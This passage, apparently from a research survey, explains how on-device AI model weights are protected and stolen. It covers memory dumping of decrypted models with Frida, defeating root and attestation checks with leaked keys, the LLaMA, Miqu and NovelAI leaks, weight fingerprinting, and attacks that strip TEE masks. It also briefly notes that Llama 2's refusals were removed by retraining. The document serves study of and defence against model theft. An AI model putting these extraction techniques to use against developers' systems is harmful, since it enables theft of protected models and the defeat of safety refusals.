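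Splitting a weight into parts, such as 6 and 2, can make the original weights harder to study, but it doesn't prevent code-lifting, because a thief can copy the parts together. *Attack and Defense Landscape* describes this as a general limit on obfuscation, since the disguised parts must still combine into the original model whenever a legitimate user runs it.

MMGuard counters copying by making selected layers of the model depend on a key, which the app computes partly from its own signature. But the app computes the key on the phone, where an attacker can study or alter the code. MMGuard also worked automatically on only 37 of the 43 apps in its tests.

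Developers can also turn the model into program code, so the package contains no model file for an attacker to find. Researchers have responded with decompilers that turn the code back into a model. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents one. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that another, REDLC, recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. REDLC works on the output of one compiler, so this result doesn't mean every model in code form is easy to recover.

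### How the owner defeats the checks

Android and iOS normally prevent one app from reading another's memory. A phone's owner can remove this restriction by gaining root access. Many Android phones let the owner do this by unlocking the bootloader and installing a modified operating system. On other Android phones and on iPhones, gaining root access requires finding and exploiting a flaw in the system.

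To detect root access, an app might look for files that rooting tools leave behind or test whether it can write to a folder that should be locked. An owner who controls the operating system can make it hide the files and report that the folder is locked, much as pirates' hypervisors falsified Denuvo's hardware readings.

Dynamic instrumentation lets the attacker change individual parts of the app while it runs. For example, if a function returns "yes" when the phone is rooted, the attacker can insert code at its start that always returns "no". The change exists only in memory, so a self-integrity check of the app's stored file will not detect it. A check of the code in memory might, but the attacker can alter that check in the same way. Developers can scatter checks through the app, as Denuvo does, but this only increases the number the attacker has to find.

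An attacker who wants only the model may not have to understand much of this code. Most apps run their models with a standard inference library, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite (now called LiteRT). The library can't use an encrypted file, so the app has to decrypt the model and pass it on in a format the library supports. Even if the developer has hidden the key and decryption routine well, the library's functions and file formats are public, so attackers know where to look for the decrypted model and how to recognize it.

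*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple tool that copies decrypted models from an app's memory. The tool uses Frida, a widely available instrumentation program, to watch the memory and save each large block just before the app releases it. It then searches for the layer names and other markers that known model formats contain. If it doesn't recognise the format, it looks for a block of the same size as the encrypted file. The researchers listed 15 apps whose models they had recovered. This method was enough for 12 of them, which hadn't erased the decrypted models before releasing the memory.

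Extra encryption didn't help much. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and then encrypted the archive, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The usual method failed, so the researchers copied a larger region of the app's memory and found the model there. The developer of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted its list of more than a thousand input features. The researchers got the list by instrumenting the decryption function.

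Sun and colleagues recovered all five of the TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite models they got running, but none of the three that used NCNN, a less familiar library from Tencent. Less familiar software may therefore help protect models, but the sample is too small to show that NCNN is safer, especially since it is also a public library. A developer could write a private library instead, but would have to maintain it and make it work with the graphics and AI chips in many different phones.

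### How many models were exposed?

The first large survey used apps from September 2018. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, or 16,500 in total. They searched the apps' code for traces of known AI frameworks, found 211 apps that used deep learning, and extracted 176 models from 71 of them.

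Xu and colleagues could determine how well 120 models were protected. Developers had obfuscated 47 of them (39.2%), including 23 (19.2%) also encrypted or stored in a custom format. The other 73 had neither protection. These figures may understate how common protection was, because the 140 apps from which the researchers extracted no models may have included the best-protected models. Some of those apps may also have downloaded their models after installation.

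Sun and colleagues examined a larger sample of 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They identified encrypted models by measuring how random each file looked, since good encryption leaves no visible pattern. They found 1,468 apps containing models, and 602 of these (41%) didn't encrypt them.

Only 26% of the apps with models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. One of the Chinese stores supplied more than three-quarters of all the apps with models, so the 41% average understates the share of unprotected apps on Google Play, which was about 74%.

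The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from memory on their own phones.

| | Google Play | Chinese stores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | 23 | 59 | 82 |
| Apps whose AI feature they got running | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Apps whose model they recovered | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The paper gives the success rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. Those 18 apps are 22% of all the apps tested. The 22% figure understates what a determined attacker could do, because many of the failures had nothing to do with the model's protection. Some Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account, which the researchers didn't have. The 62% figure leaves these cases out, but it covers only 29 apps, and the researchers didn't choose the Chinese ones at random.

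A single extraction could also affect many apps, because developers often buy models from specialist companies. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model in 81 apps, and the 18 models they recovered appeared in 347 apps altogether. The seller's model was only as safe as the least careful customer's app. Selling the same model for Android and iPhone creates a similar weakness. *Attack and Defense Landscape* mentions researchers who used the Android versions of apps to prepare attacks on the models in the iPhone versions.

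### Later studies, and what they missed

To use a copied model, a thief may also need to know, for example, what size an input image should be and what each output number means. DeMistify, a later tool, finds the parts of the app that prepare the input and interpret the output, and reuses them with the model. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 82.73%, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. *NeuroDeX* gives the same percentage but describes it as a share of models. Either way, the figure measures how often the tool could reuse a model, so it can't be compared directly with Sun's figures for encrypted models.

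In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a tool to help developers protect their models. It lets an app store watermark a model in a finished app by planting a response to certain inputs, which the owner can later use to recognise a stolen copy. The tool succeeded on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81.14%). This figure measures successful watermarking rather than theft, although the tool had to extract each model before changing it. Some failures were due to protections against altered apps and to unfamiliar decryption routines.

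In a small preliminary test, Huang and colleagues also found that Sun's approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models they tried. Some recovered models lacked information needed to use them, and in other cases the tool had copied the wrong part of memory. They improved the method to recover some of the missing information, but unfamiliar decryption routines remained a problem.

There is no good recent count of how many apps leave their models unprotected. *THEMIS* describes most of these models as unprotected, but it cites the studies by Xu and Sun, whose data were already several years old. *Attack and Defense Landscape* cites the same two studies in July 2026 and gives no newer figure. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* mentions a survey of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models, but the number of models needs checking because it exactly matches the number of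 apps in Xu's sample. Developers may well protect their models better than they did in 2018, now that phone makers offer encryption.

A new count using the old methods would still miss some models. Searching app packages doesn't find models that apps download later. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained an AI library but no model, which suggests that those apps downloaded their models. Searching for known libraries also misses apps that use obscure ones. In a test on 219 apps known to contain AI, Sun's tool missed 30, or 14%. The tool searched only ordinary memory, so it could not have recovered a model that stayed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

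The surveys also provide little evidence about language models. Half the models that Xu and colleagues extracted were smaller than 1.6 MB, and the models in Sun's list of recovered examples ranged from 60 KB to 20 MB. A language model of several gigabytes is too large for most developers to put in the package, so an app would usually download it separately. A search of packages would therefore miss many of the most valuable models.

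### Letting a server decide

If a developer keeps the model or its decryption key on a server, an attacker can't get it just by removing checks from the app. The server can require evidence that the app and phone are genuine before sending it.

On Android, the app requests this evidence from Google through Play Integrity. The request contains a one-time value so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer. Google reports whether the app is the version that Google Play distributed and whether the user got it there. It also gives the phone up to three levels of approval. The basic level requires only simple checks, the middle one requires a genuine phone that Google has certified, and the strong one requires a recent security update and evidence from the phone's hardware.

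To use App Attest, an app creates a key pair in the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that the private key never leaves. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device, and the app uses the key to sign later requests to the developer's server. Apple's certificate can't guarantee that the phone's operating system is uncompromised.

Both services work only if the server enforces the result. If the server sends the model to everyone and leaves the app to check the result, an attacker can alter that check like any other. Strict enforcement also excludes some honest customers, such as people who have installed an alternative version of Android. In mainland China, where Google's services are generally unavailable, developers can't rely on Play Integrity.

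A modified phone used to be able to get Play Integrity's middle level of approval by reporting that it was an older model, from which Google didn't expect hardware evidence. In May 2025 Google began requiring hardware evidence for this level on phones with Android 13 or later.

### Leaked attestation keys

The hardware evidence on Android comes from a key that is supposed to stay inside the phone's TEE or security chip. When an app asks for an attestation, the hardware signs a statement with this key that includes whether the bootloader is locked, whether the phone started an approved operating system, and how recent its security updates are. A chain of certificates connects the key to Google, so a server can check the signature without knowing anything else about the phone.

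Anyone who obtains one of these keys can sign false statements. Keys have leaked repeatedly, and people who modify their phones share them online, often to run a banking app on a rooted phone. The modified operating system intercepts the app's request and returns a statement, signed with the leaked key, that the bootloader is locked. The signature is valid, and nothing in the statement shows that the key came from a different phone.

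Google publishes a list of revoked certificates. Once Google adds a leaked key's certificate, servers that check the list will reject statements signed with that key. People then look for another leaked key. Something similar happened with PlayReady, where Security Explorations replaced a revoked identity in less than an hour.

Revocation can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Android's rules for manufacturers require many phones to share an attestation key so that apps can't use it to track one person. The rules suggest 100,000 phones per key. If someone extracts the key from one of them and Google revokes it, some apps may stop working for the other 99,999 owners. The studios faced the same dilemma when Xing Technology exposed the DVD key that all its customers used.

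Google's newer system, optional in Android 12 and required for new phones with Android 13, avoids most of this problem. Each phone proves its identity to Google's server and receives short-lived certificates, so the factory no longer installs a shared attestation key. The phone renews these certificates over the internet without its owner noticing, whereas a Blu-ray player had to wait for a new disc. If one phone's identity leaks, Google can stop issuing certificates to that phone without affecting others.

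Attackers can use the old keys to impersonate phones that depend on them for as long as servers accept those phones. A developer who blocks these phones will lose the customers who own them.

Even a valid attestation signed with an uncompromised key mainly describes how the phone started. An attacker who later exploits a kernel flaw can control the phone while its hardware still correctly reports that it started an approved operating system. The server can require recent security updates, which helps against known flaws but not new ones.

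These gaps matter more for a model than for a bank. Suppose a new key leaks every four weeks, and Google revokes each one after a week. A bank that relied on attestation would be exposed to forgers a quarter of the time, but could refuse their later transactions once Google revoked the key. A developer that offered the same model for 26 weeks would give a thief six or seven chances to download it, and the thief needs only one.

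### Hours of work for each model

Developers can reply that hardening only has to stop casual copying, and there is some evidence that it does. A script can unpack thousands of apps and collect every readable model. Encryption prevents this, and Nayan and colleagues consider even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale extraction. To get an encrypted model from memory, someone usually has to install the app, perhaps open an account, and find the feature that uses the model, and Nayan and colleagues think whether this works depends partly on luck.

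Sun and colleagues measured some of this extra work. They limited themselves to two hours per app, because the easiest apps took less than an hour and the hardest could take several. Trying all 866 apps with encrypted models for two hours each would take 1,732 hours, or about 43 working weeks. An attacker could skip many of these apps, because they contain the same models as others.

A few hours is very little work for someone who wants one valuable model. Spending two hours on each of the 82 apps that Sun and colleagues tested would take 164 hours and yield 18 models, or about nine hours per model including the failures. They put a machine-learning engineer's salary at $145,000 a year, about $70 an hour, so each model would cost roughly $640 in labour. Face++, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for an offline licence to one model.

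Stealing a model's licence can be easier than extracting the model. Sun and colleagues found that developers often left the licence file unprotected in the package, so another company could copy it and use the model. They found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. Some of this sharing may have been legitimate, but the researchers thought that sharing a single licence so widely was probably illegal.

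The labour estimate is rough and probably out of date. It uses failures from apps that the researchers simply couldn't register for, and a modern app may combine stronger obfuscation with attestation. But the researchers deliberately used simple methods, and anyone can reuse tools published since.

Some model owners were unprepared for even these simple attacks. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised how serious the consequences could be. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for hardware that could encrypt them securely. The fifth, which had already encrypted its models, began working with security specialists on stronger protection.

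## Model weights that got out: Gemini Nano, LLaMA and Miqu

The largest model that Sun and colleagues listed among those they recovered was 20 MB. Since 2024, Google's Chrome browser has installed a much larger one, Gemini Nano, on desktop computers, where it helps detect scams and lets websites summarise or proofread text. Chrome stores the model's weights in an ordinary folder, where anyone can find them. Two better-known language models, LLaMA and Miqu, became public without anyone attacking a device.

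### A language model in a browser folder

Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when a website or browser feature first needs it, according to Chrome for Developers' *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome tests the PC's graphics chip to decide whether to download a larger version, such as one with four billion weights, or a smaller one with about two billion. When Google releases an update, Chrome downloads the whole new model and replaces the old one. It also deletes the model if the disk is nearly full.

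Chrome stores Gemini Nano's weights in a file called weights.bin. Many people first heard of it in May 2026, when the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome had installed the 4 GB file without asking. He estimated that the file might reach 500 million devices. An Engadget reporter found it on a Mac and deleted it, but Chrome put it back several minutes later (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*).

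By then, copies of an earlier version had been public for about two years. In 2024 a user called wave-on-discord uploaded a 1.78 GB weights.bin, titled *gemini-nano*, to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Another user posted a copy of the same size from a test version of Chrome. Both copies came with notes that they would run in MediaPipe, Google's public toolkit for running models. So any encryption Google applied to the 2024 file didn't stop people from using it outside Chrome.

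Chrome's code also suggests that the file was unencrypted. An early version of Chromium (2023), the open-source project behind the browser, loads the weights file into memory and passes it to a separate library, ChromeML, without decrypting it. The code can't rule out decryption inside ChromeML, but MediaPipe ran the 2024 file without that library.

It is less certain whether the 4 GB file of 2026 is as easy to use. Google's description of how Chrome manages the model covers downloads, updates and deletion in detail but doesn't mention encryption. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) announced that Google had published the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome. The published engine would help an attacker recognise a decrypted model, as public libraries do in the apps built on them.

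### How much of Gemini Nano is secret?

Google may not have been trying to keep these weights secret. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4, a family of models anyone may download, modify and sell under the Apache licence. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) calls Gemma 4 the foundation of the next Gemini Nano. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full on the larger E4B.

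"Based on" doesn't mean the weights are identical. Chou and Chang mention additional performance optimisations in Nano 4, which could involve changing the weights. The description in litert-community's model card for the public E2B file, *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, comes closer to equating Gemma 4 with Nano. It lists Gemma 4 as available on supported Android phones "as Gemini Nano".

The Chrome version may be different again. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting to run Chrome's AI features on Gemma 4 in a test version of the browser, but couldn't confirm that it worked. The previous generation of Gemini Nano on phones shared its architecture with another open model, Gemma 3n, according to the Android Developers Blog (2025). Two models can have the same architecture and completely different weights, so the shared architecture doesn't show that Google had already published the weights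 in Chrome.

Still, someone who copies weights.bin probably gains little over someone who downloads Gemma. The unpublished part may be mostly fine-tuning and LoRA weights, small sets of extra weights that Chrome downloads to adapt the model to a task such as proofreading. Microsoft went further and built an openly published model, Phi-4-mini, into its Edge browser, as *You can finally use the new Prompt API* explains.

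The Chrome case is therefore poor evidence about how long good protection would last, because Google doesn't seem to have used any. It does show that one of the largest AI companies was willing to put a small language model on ordinary PCs in a form their owners could copy, though Google keeps its most capable models on its own servers.

### When extraction helps people fool the model

Some models need secrecy for a different reason. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The system used a neural network, NeuralHash, to turn each photo into a short code that was supposed to be the same for similar photos. Less than two weeks later, a developer published a way to convert Apple's model into a standard format that runs on a PC. He had found the model in versions of iOS that Apple had been shipping since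 December 2020.

Within hours, other people had made two unrelated pictures that produced the same code. The weights make this much easier, because an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would alter the code and then adjust the pixels step by step. Apple replied that this version wasn't final and that its servers would run a second check. It dropped the plan in 2022.

NeuralHash had been on iPhones for about eight months before its extraction became public. Hardly anyone outside Apple had a reason to look for it before the announcement, so the extraction itself may have taken less time.

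*Breaking SafetyCore (2025)* describes a similar extraction, on a Google Pixel 6, of a model from SafetyCore, an Android service that classifies sensitive images. The article then uses the extracted model to develop attacks against it. A developer that ships a filter therefore has to worry about extraction even if nobody would want to copy the filter for their own product.

Less is publicly known about attacks on Apple's on-device language models. The model Apple opened to app developers in 2025 has about three billion weights, compressed to roughly two bits each, or about 0.75 GB in total. Apple also gave registered developers a customisation toolkit that included model files for a particular version of the system. These developers could therefore get a form of the model under licence, without breaking into an iPhone.

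### Three leaks that didn't involve a user's device

The image models of NovelAI, a company that sells story-writing and image-generation services, leaked in October 2022, days after their launch. Intruders broke into the company's code repositories, and a torrent with the weights and source code appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent get pieces of the file from one another, so there is no single server to shut down. NovelAI acknowledged the breach and kept its service running. Enthusiasts already had software that could run the models, because they were fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, which was public.

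In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It shared them only with researchers it had approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, they were on 4chan as a torrent. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights.

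A programmer called shawwn described how little those requests could achieve. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files he already had. One contained the leaker's download link to Meta's server, which still worked and ran at 220 MB a second. At two bytes per weight, the four models take up about 236 GB, so he could download them all in about 18 minutes. He told everyone, and Meta shut off the link within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes putting a full copy on a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

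The third leak came through a customer of Mistral, a French AI company. Around 28 January 2024, someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" posted a Mistral model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, as Dataconomy (2024) reported. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public.

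According to VentureBeat, Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had finished the model's main training about four months earlier, on the day it released its first model, and had better models coming. Still, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in enthusiasts' first tests, the leaked model mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and sometimes beat the stronger Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as a service.

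None of these leaks required anyone to defeat a TEE, a hypervisor or an obfuscated app. Stronger protection on users' phones would not have prevented the NovelAI leak, because the weights came from the company's own systems. To prevent their leaks, Meta and Mistral would have needed a way to let researchers and customers run a model without giving them an unprotected copy.

No leak as prominent as these three seems to have come to light in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that companies have become better at preventing leaks. The people behind these three wanted everyone to have the models, and more secretive thieves may have gone unnoticed.

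### Why a leak is permanent

A weights file stays identical to the original no matter how many times people copy it. Google can delete weights.bin from Chrome's folder, but, as with a decrypted film, it can't recall a copy that the device's owner has moved elsewhere.

People who have a leaked model also make it easier to use, for example by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4. The largest LLaMA model takes up 130 GB at 16 bits per weight but about 33 GB at four bits, and the smallest shrinks to about 3.5 GB. Within about a week of the torrent, an enthusiast's program called llama.cpp was running the smallest model on a laptop.

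Miqu leaked in quantised form, and other users soon produced what they called an unquantised version. They couldn't recover the original weights, because a weight rounded to 0.4 could have been 0.437 or 0.372. Instead, they stored the rounded weights in the longer format that common training software accepts, so that others could fine-tune the model. Miqu did well in tests even though its weights were approximate.

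A thief may need some of the developer's know-how to get good results from a stolen model. At first, many people thought LLaMA's answers were terrible. According to shawwn, Meta's sample program chose words too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition. Within hours, he had changed a few settings and got results he thought were close to GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time.

LLaMA also hadn't been trained to follow instructions. On 6 March shawwn predicted that someone would probably turn it into a personal ChatGPT within two years. A week later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions reasonably well. They published their training data, which anyone with the leaked weights could then use.

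Models descended from a leak can be hard to separate from legitimate ones. People can merge two models that started from the same original by averaging their weights, so a weight of 0.40 in one and 0.60 in the other becomes 0.50. Enthusiasts merged NovelAI's leaked image models with others derived from Stable Diffusion. Each merged file contains part of NovelAI's model but isn't an exact copy, so a website that blocks only exact copies won't block it.

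The same freedom lets people retrain a model to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

### Takedowns and successors

Takedowns removed at least one copy of LLaMA from GitHub, but they didn't remove the torrent. The head of Hugging Face also warned users against uploading the weights, and a company with lawyers and customers would hesitate to build a product on a model it had no licence for. But takedowns work best against people who obey the law and can be found, and those people are the least likely to misuse the model.

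Releasing better models probably did more to protect the companies' business. Mistral released Mistral Large, a stronger model, about four weeks after the Miqu leak. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, free for most commercial uses, which left few reasons to choose the leaked LLaMA. How fast demand for a leaked model falls also depends on the rest of the market.

### Fingerprints in the weights

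The developer can also try to find out who leaked the model. Meta's case was unusually easy because the leaker had left their download link in the torrent, and shawwn thought Meta could compare it with its list of approved people. Meta doesn't appear to have named anyone publicly. A more careful leaker would remove the link, so the developer needs a mark in the weights themselves, as in the traitor tracing designed for discs.

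Suppose a developer picks 10,000 weights and moves each one up or down by 0.005, in a different random pattern for each customer. The table shows four of these weights in customer A's and customer B's copies, before and after a leaker rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1.

| Original weight | A's copy | B's copy | A's copy, rounded | B's copy, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.420 | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
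| 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.442 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| −0.130 | −0.135 | −0.125 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.257 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Rounding erases the mark in the first and third rows but not in the others. About one marked weight in ten is close enough to a rounding boundary for the mark to survive, which leaves 1,000 of the 10,000. The leaked copy will match the leaker's pattern at all 1,000 and an innocent customer's at about 500. Even if retraining reduces the leaker's matches to 600, an innocent customer's pattern would almost never match that many by chance, since its count usually varies by only about 16 either side of 500.

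Real cases are harder than this example. A leaker who suspects a fingerprint can merge copies from several customers, or reorder the neurons so that the developer has to work out the new order before looking for the fingerprint.

Miqu is the best-known leak of a watermarked model, but it provides little evidence of how well watermarks work. Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked, and Mistral knew that a customer's employee was responsible. He didn't say whether Mistral had identified the source through the watermark or in some other way.

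Fingerprints are more useful to a developer with 20 business partners than to one with millions of users. A partner has signed a contract under its own name, but the fingerprint in a copy taken from a phone might lead only to a false name or to someone whose phone was stolen.

Marking each copy also makes distribution harder. Sending every user a separately marked 4 GB file would be expensive. The developer could instead send everyone the same file, along with a personal list of 10,000 small changes that takes up perhaps 50 KB. But if the phone applies those changes after the download, its owner can try to copy the weights before they are marked.

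## Locking a model to a key or to trusted hardware

LLaMA and Miqu leaked because researchers and customers had files that would run on any computer. Researchers have proposed making copies less portable, either by requiring a secret key for the model to work properly or by making it run only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor.

### Networks that need a key

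One kind of lock requires users to scramble a model's inputs with a secret key. In 2020 MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya trained an image classifier on pictures whose pixels they had shuffled within small blocks, using such a key. When users shuffled their own pictures with the same key, the model was right 94% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary model. With a wrong key it was right 20% of the time.

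Other designs lock the weights. DeepLock (2020) encrypts every weight with keys derived from one master key. AdvParams (2021) alters only 23 to 48 influential weights, which reduced accuracy by over 80% in its tests. Several newer schemes rearrange the weights. A tiny network can illustrate this, with two inputs, a and b, and three hidden units, which are values it computes on the way to its answer.

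```
hidden units:  2a + b,  a − b,  3b
answer:        1 × first + 10 × second − 2 × third
```

For a = 3 and b = 1, the hidden units are 7, 2 and 3, and the answer is 7 + 20 − 6 = 21. If the developer stores the hidden units in the order 3b, 2a + b, a − b, their values are 3, 7 and 2. If the developer also reorders the second layer's weights to −2, 1 and 10, the answer is −6 + 7 + 20 = 21. The two versions give the same answer for every input, because each hidden unit is still multiplied by its own weight and the order of addition doesn't matter.

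To lock the network, the developer rearranges only the first layer. The second layer then receives its values in the wrong order, so the answer becomes 3 + 70 − 4 = 69. The key is a list of where each value belongs. Three units have only six possible orders, but the number of orders for 4,096 units is about 13,000 digits long, so nobody could try them all.

However, something has to put the values back in order whenever a legitimate user wants an answer. If the user's device does this, it must hold the key, and the user can search its memory for the key as hackers did for Blu-ray keys. Shuffled pixels and DeepLock's master key have the same weakness. These locks therefore add little to ordinary encryption of the model file. They would help if the file leaked without its key, for example from a download server.

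A thief may also be able to repair a locked model without finding the key. An attacker with 2% of the original training pictures could raise the accuracy of the pixel-shuffling model by 20 percentage points. Retraining brought the accuracy of models locked by AdvParams back to between 56% and 64%. These experiments used small image models, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

### Permission for every query

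*OML* (Cheng, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme, whose name is short for open, monetizable and loyal. Anyone can download and run the model, but each query needs a new permission code from the model's owner, who can charge for the code or refuse to issue it.

Cheng explains that putting a permission check in front of the model fails because the user has the whole program and can remove the check, as hobbyists did with floppy-disk protection. The check has to be built into the model so that removing it ruins the answers. Cheng considers three main ways to do this.

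- **Obfuscation** hides the check in the code and the network. For example, a failed check could change a step that raises negative values to 0, so that it raises everything below 1 to 1.
- **A TEE** decrypts the weights and checks the permission where the user can't interfere.
- **Fully homomorphic encryption** lets the device calculate with encrypted weights. It produces an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt.

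Fully homomorphic encryption avoids the problem of having the key on the device, but Cheng estimates that it takes around 1,000 times the normal computation. A phone that usually produces five tokens (word fragments) a second would take 200 seconds for each one, or about five and a half hours for a hundred. The phone would also need to contact the model's owner for every answer, which removes one of the main reasons to have a model on a phone.

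Cheng accepts that obfuscation only makes reverse engineering harder. He also argues that perfect protection is impossible against someone who controls the program and can make unlimited authorised queries, because the answers alone eventually contain enough information to reconstruct what the model does. To prevent this, the owner would have to limit how many queries each user can make.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng presents as efficient, relies on planted answers to secret questions, like THEMIS, the watermarking tool for apps. It doesn't enforce permission in advance. Its developers put 24,576 question-and-answer pairs into an eight-billion-weight Llama model with no measurable loss on standard tests. This method could catch a company that sells access to a stolen copy, but not someone who uses the copy privately.

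### Delivering a model to a TEE

A TEE may be able to hold a key that the device's owner can't read. The developer would deliver the model in four steps.

1. The TEE starts the developer's program, which creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and a short code that identifies the program.
3. The developer's server checks the signature, the program and the processor's security updates. It then sends the encrypted weights, with a decryption key that only this TEE can open.
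4. The TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answers.

Most TEEs on consumer devices have too little memory to hold a large model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives typical limits of 16 to 64 MB for Arm's TrustZone and 128 MB for Intel's SGX on PCs. An 8 GB model is at least 125 times the TrustZone limit. TEEs on servers can use many gigabytes.

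TEEs are also slow, because most can't use the graphics chip, which does a model's many multiplications much faster than the main processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that putting a whole model in a TEE can make it 50 times slower.

Some designs enlarge the protected area. *TZ-LLM* runs a complete language model under TrustZone, and *ASGARD* extends the protection to a phone's AI accelerator, reportedly with almost no slowdown. Such designs need control of the software beneath the phone's operating system, which a phone maker has but an app developer usually doesn't. Most other designs keep a small part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on the unprotected graphics chip.

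### Rebuilding the hidden part from a public model

Dividing a model this way protects it only if the exposed part is of little use alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers built by training public models further on private data. In their attack, a thief downloads the same public model, swaps in the private model's exposed layers, and keeps the public layers as a starting point for the hidden ones. The thief then trains the combined model on a small number of the private model's answers.

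The table shows how accurate the thief's copies were, on average, compared with copies made when the whole model was inside the TEE and the thief saw only its answers.

| What the TEE protected | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.00× |
| Last layer | 3.92× |
| First four layers | 4.03× |
| Largest 1% of the weights | 3.91× |
| A random fifth of the layers | 3.76× |
| Simple steps between layers, with the other weights disguised | 4.28× |
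| Nothing | 4.28× |

In one test with 100 categories of picture, the thief's copy was right 15% of the time when the TEE held the whole model, 70% when it held only the last layer, and 82% when it held nothing. The gap between full protection and none depends partly on how many queries the thief can make. Zhang and colleagues allowed fewer than 1% as many queries as there were training examples, and a thief who made more would do better against a fully protected model.

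The disguised weights in the table came from a scheme called ShadowNet, and the attack recovered 95% of them. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why such disguises fail. Most of them only shuffle and rescale a matrix's columns, which doesn't change the proportions between the numbers in each column.

Suppose a column in the public model is (3, 4) and the developer's training changes it to (3.1, 4.0). The disguise doubles it to (6.2, 8.0) and moves it to a different position. The second number is still 1.29 times the first, close to the 1.33 in the public column. With only two numbers, other columns might match by accident, but real columns have hundreds or thousands. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, the correct public column was 0.0006 away on average and the next closest was 0.80 away.

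This attack, ArrowMatch, returned over 99% of the columns to their original positions. After further training, the thief's copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from answers alone, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights.

ArrowMatch needs a public model related to the private one, so it wouldn't work on a model that its developer trained from scratch and kept entirely private. But a developer provides that public model if it publishes one version and ships a slightly different one under protection, as Google may be doing with Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano.

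### A mask that repeats

Saini and colleagues found an attack that needs no public model. They studied a scheme called TransLinkGuard, in which the TEE stores the secret order of the hidden units. Before the TEE sends the units' values to the graphics chip, it adds a random number to each one. These numbers, called the mask, prevent an observer from telling where each value has gone. The graphics chip multiplies the masked values by the weights, and the TEE subtracts the mask's effect from the result.

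To calculate the mask's effect, the TEE has to multiply the mask by the same weights, which is the work it was meant to avoid. When Saini and colleagues used a new mask every time with a version of Llama 3, the user waited 187 seconds for the first word fragment. Preparing ten masks in advance and mixing them in random proportions reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds.

But a mixture of ten masks is much less random than a new mask. For example, a TEE might have only one prepared mask, (1, 2, 3), which it multiplies by a random number each time. An attacker who controls everything outside the TEE can give it zeros to process, and it will return only the multiplied masks, such as (2, 4, 6) and (5, 10, 15). These are all multiples of (1, 2, 3), so the attacker learns the pattern. The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (4, 8, 13). Subtracting four times the pattern, (4, 8, 12), leaves (0, 0,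 1), so the TEE must be moving the first value to third place. With ten prepared masks, the attacker needs more samples but can remove the mask in the same way.

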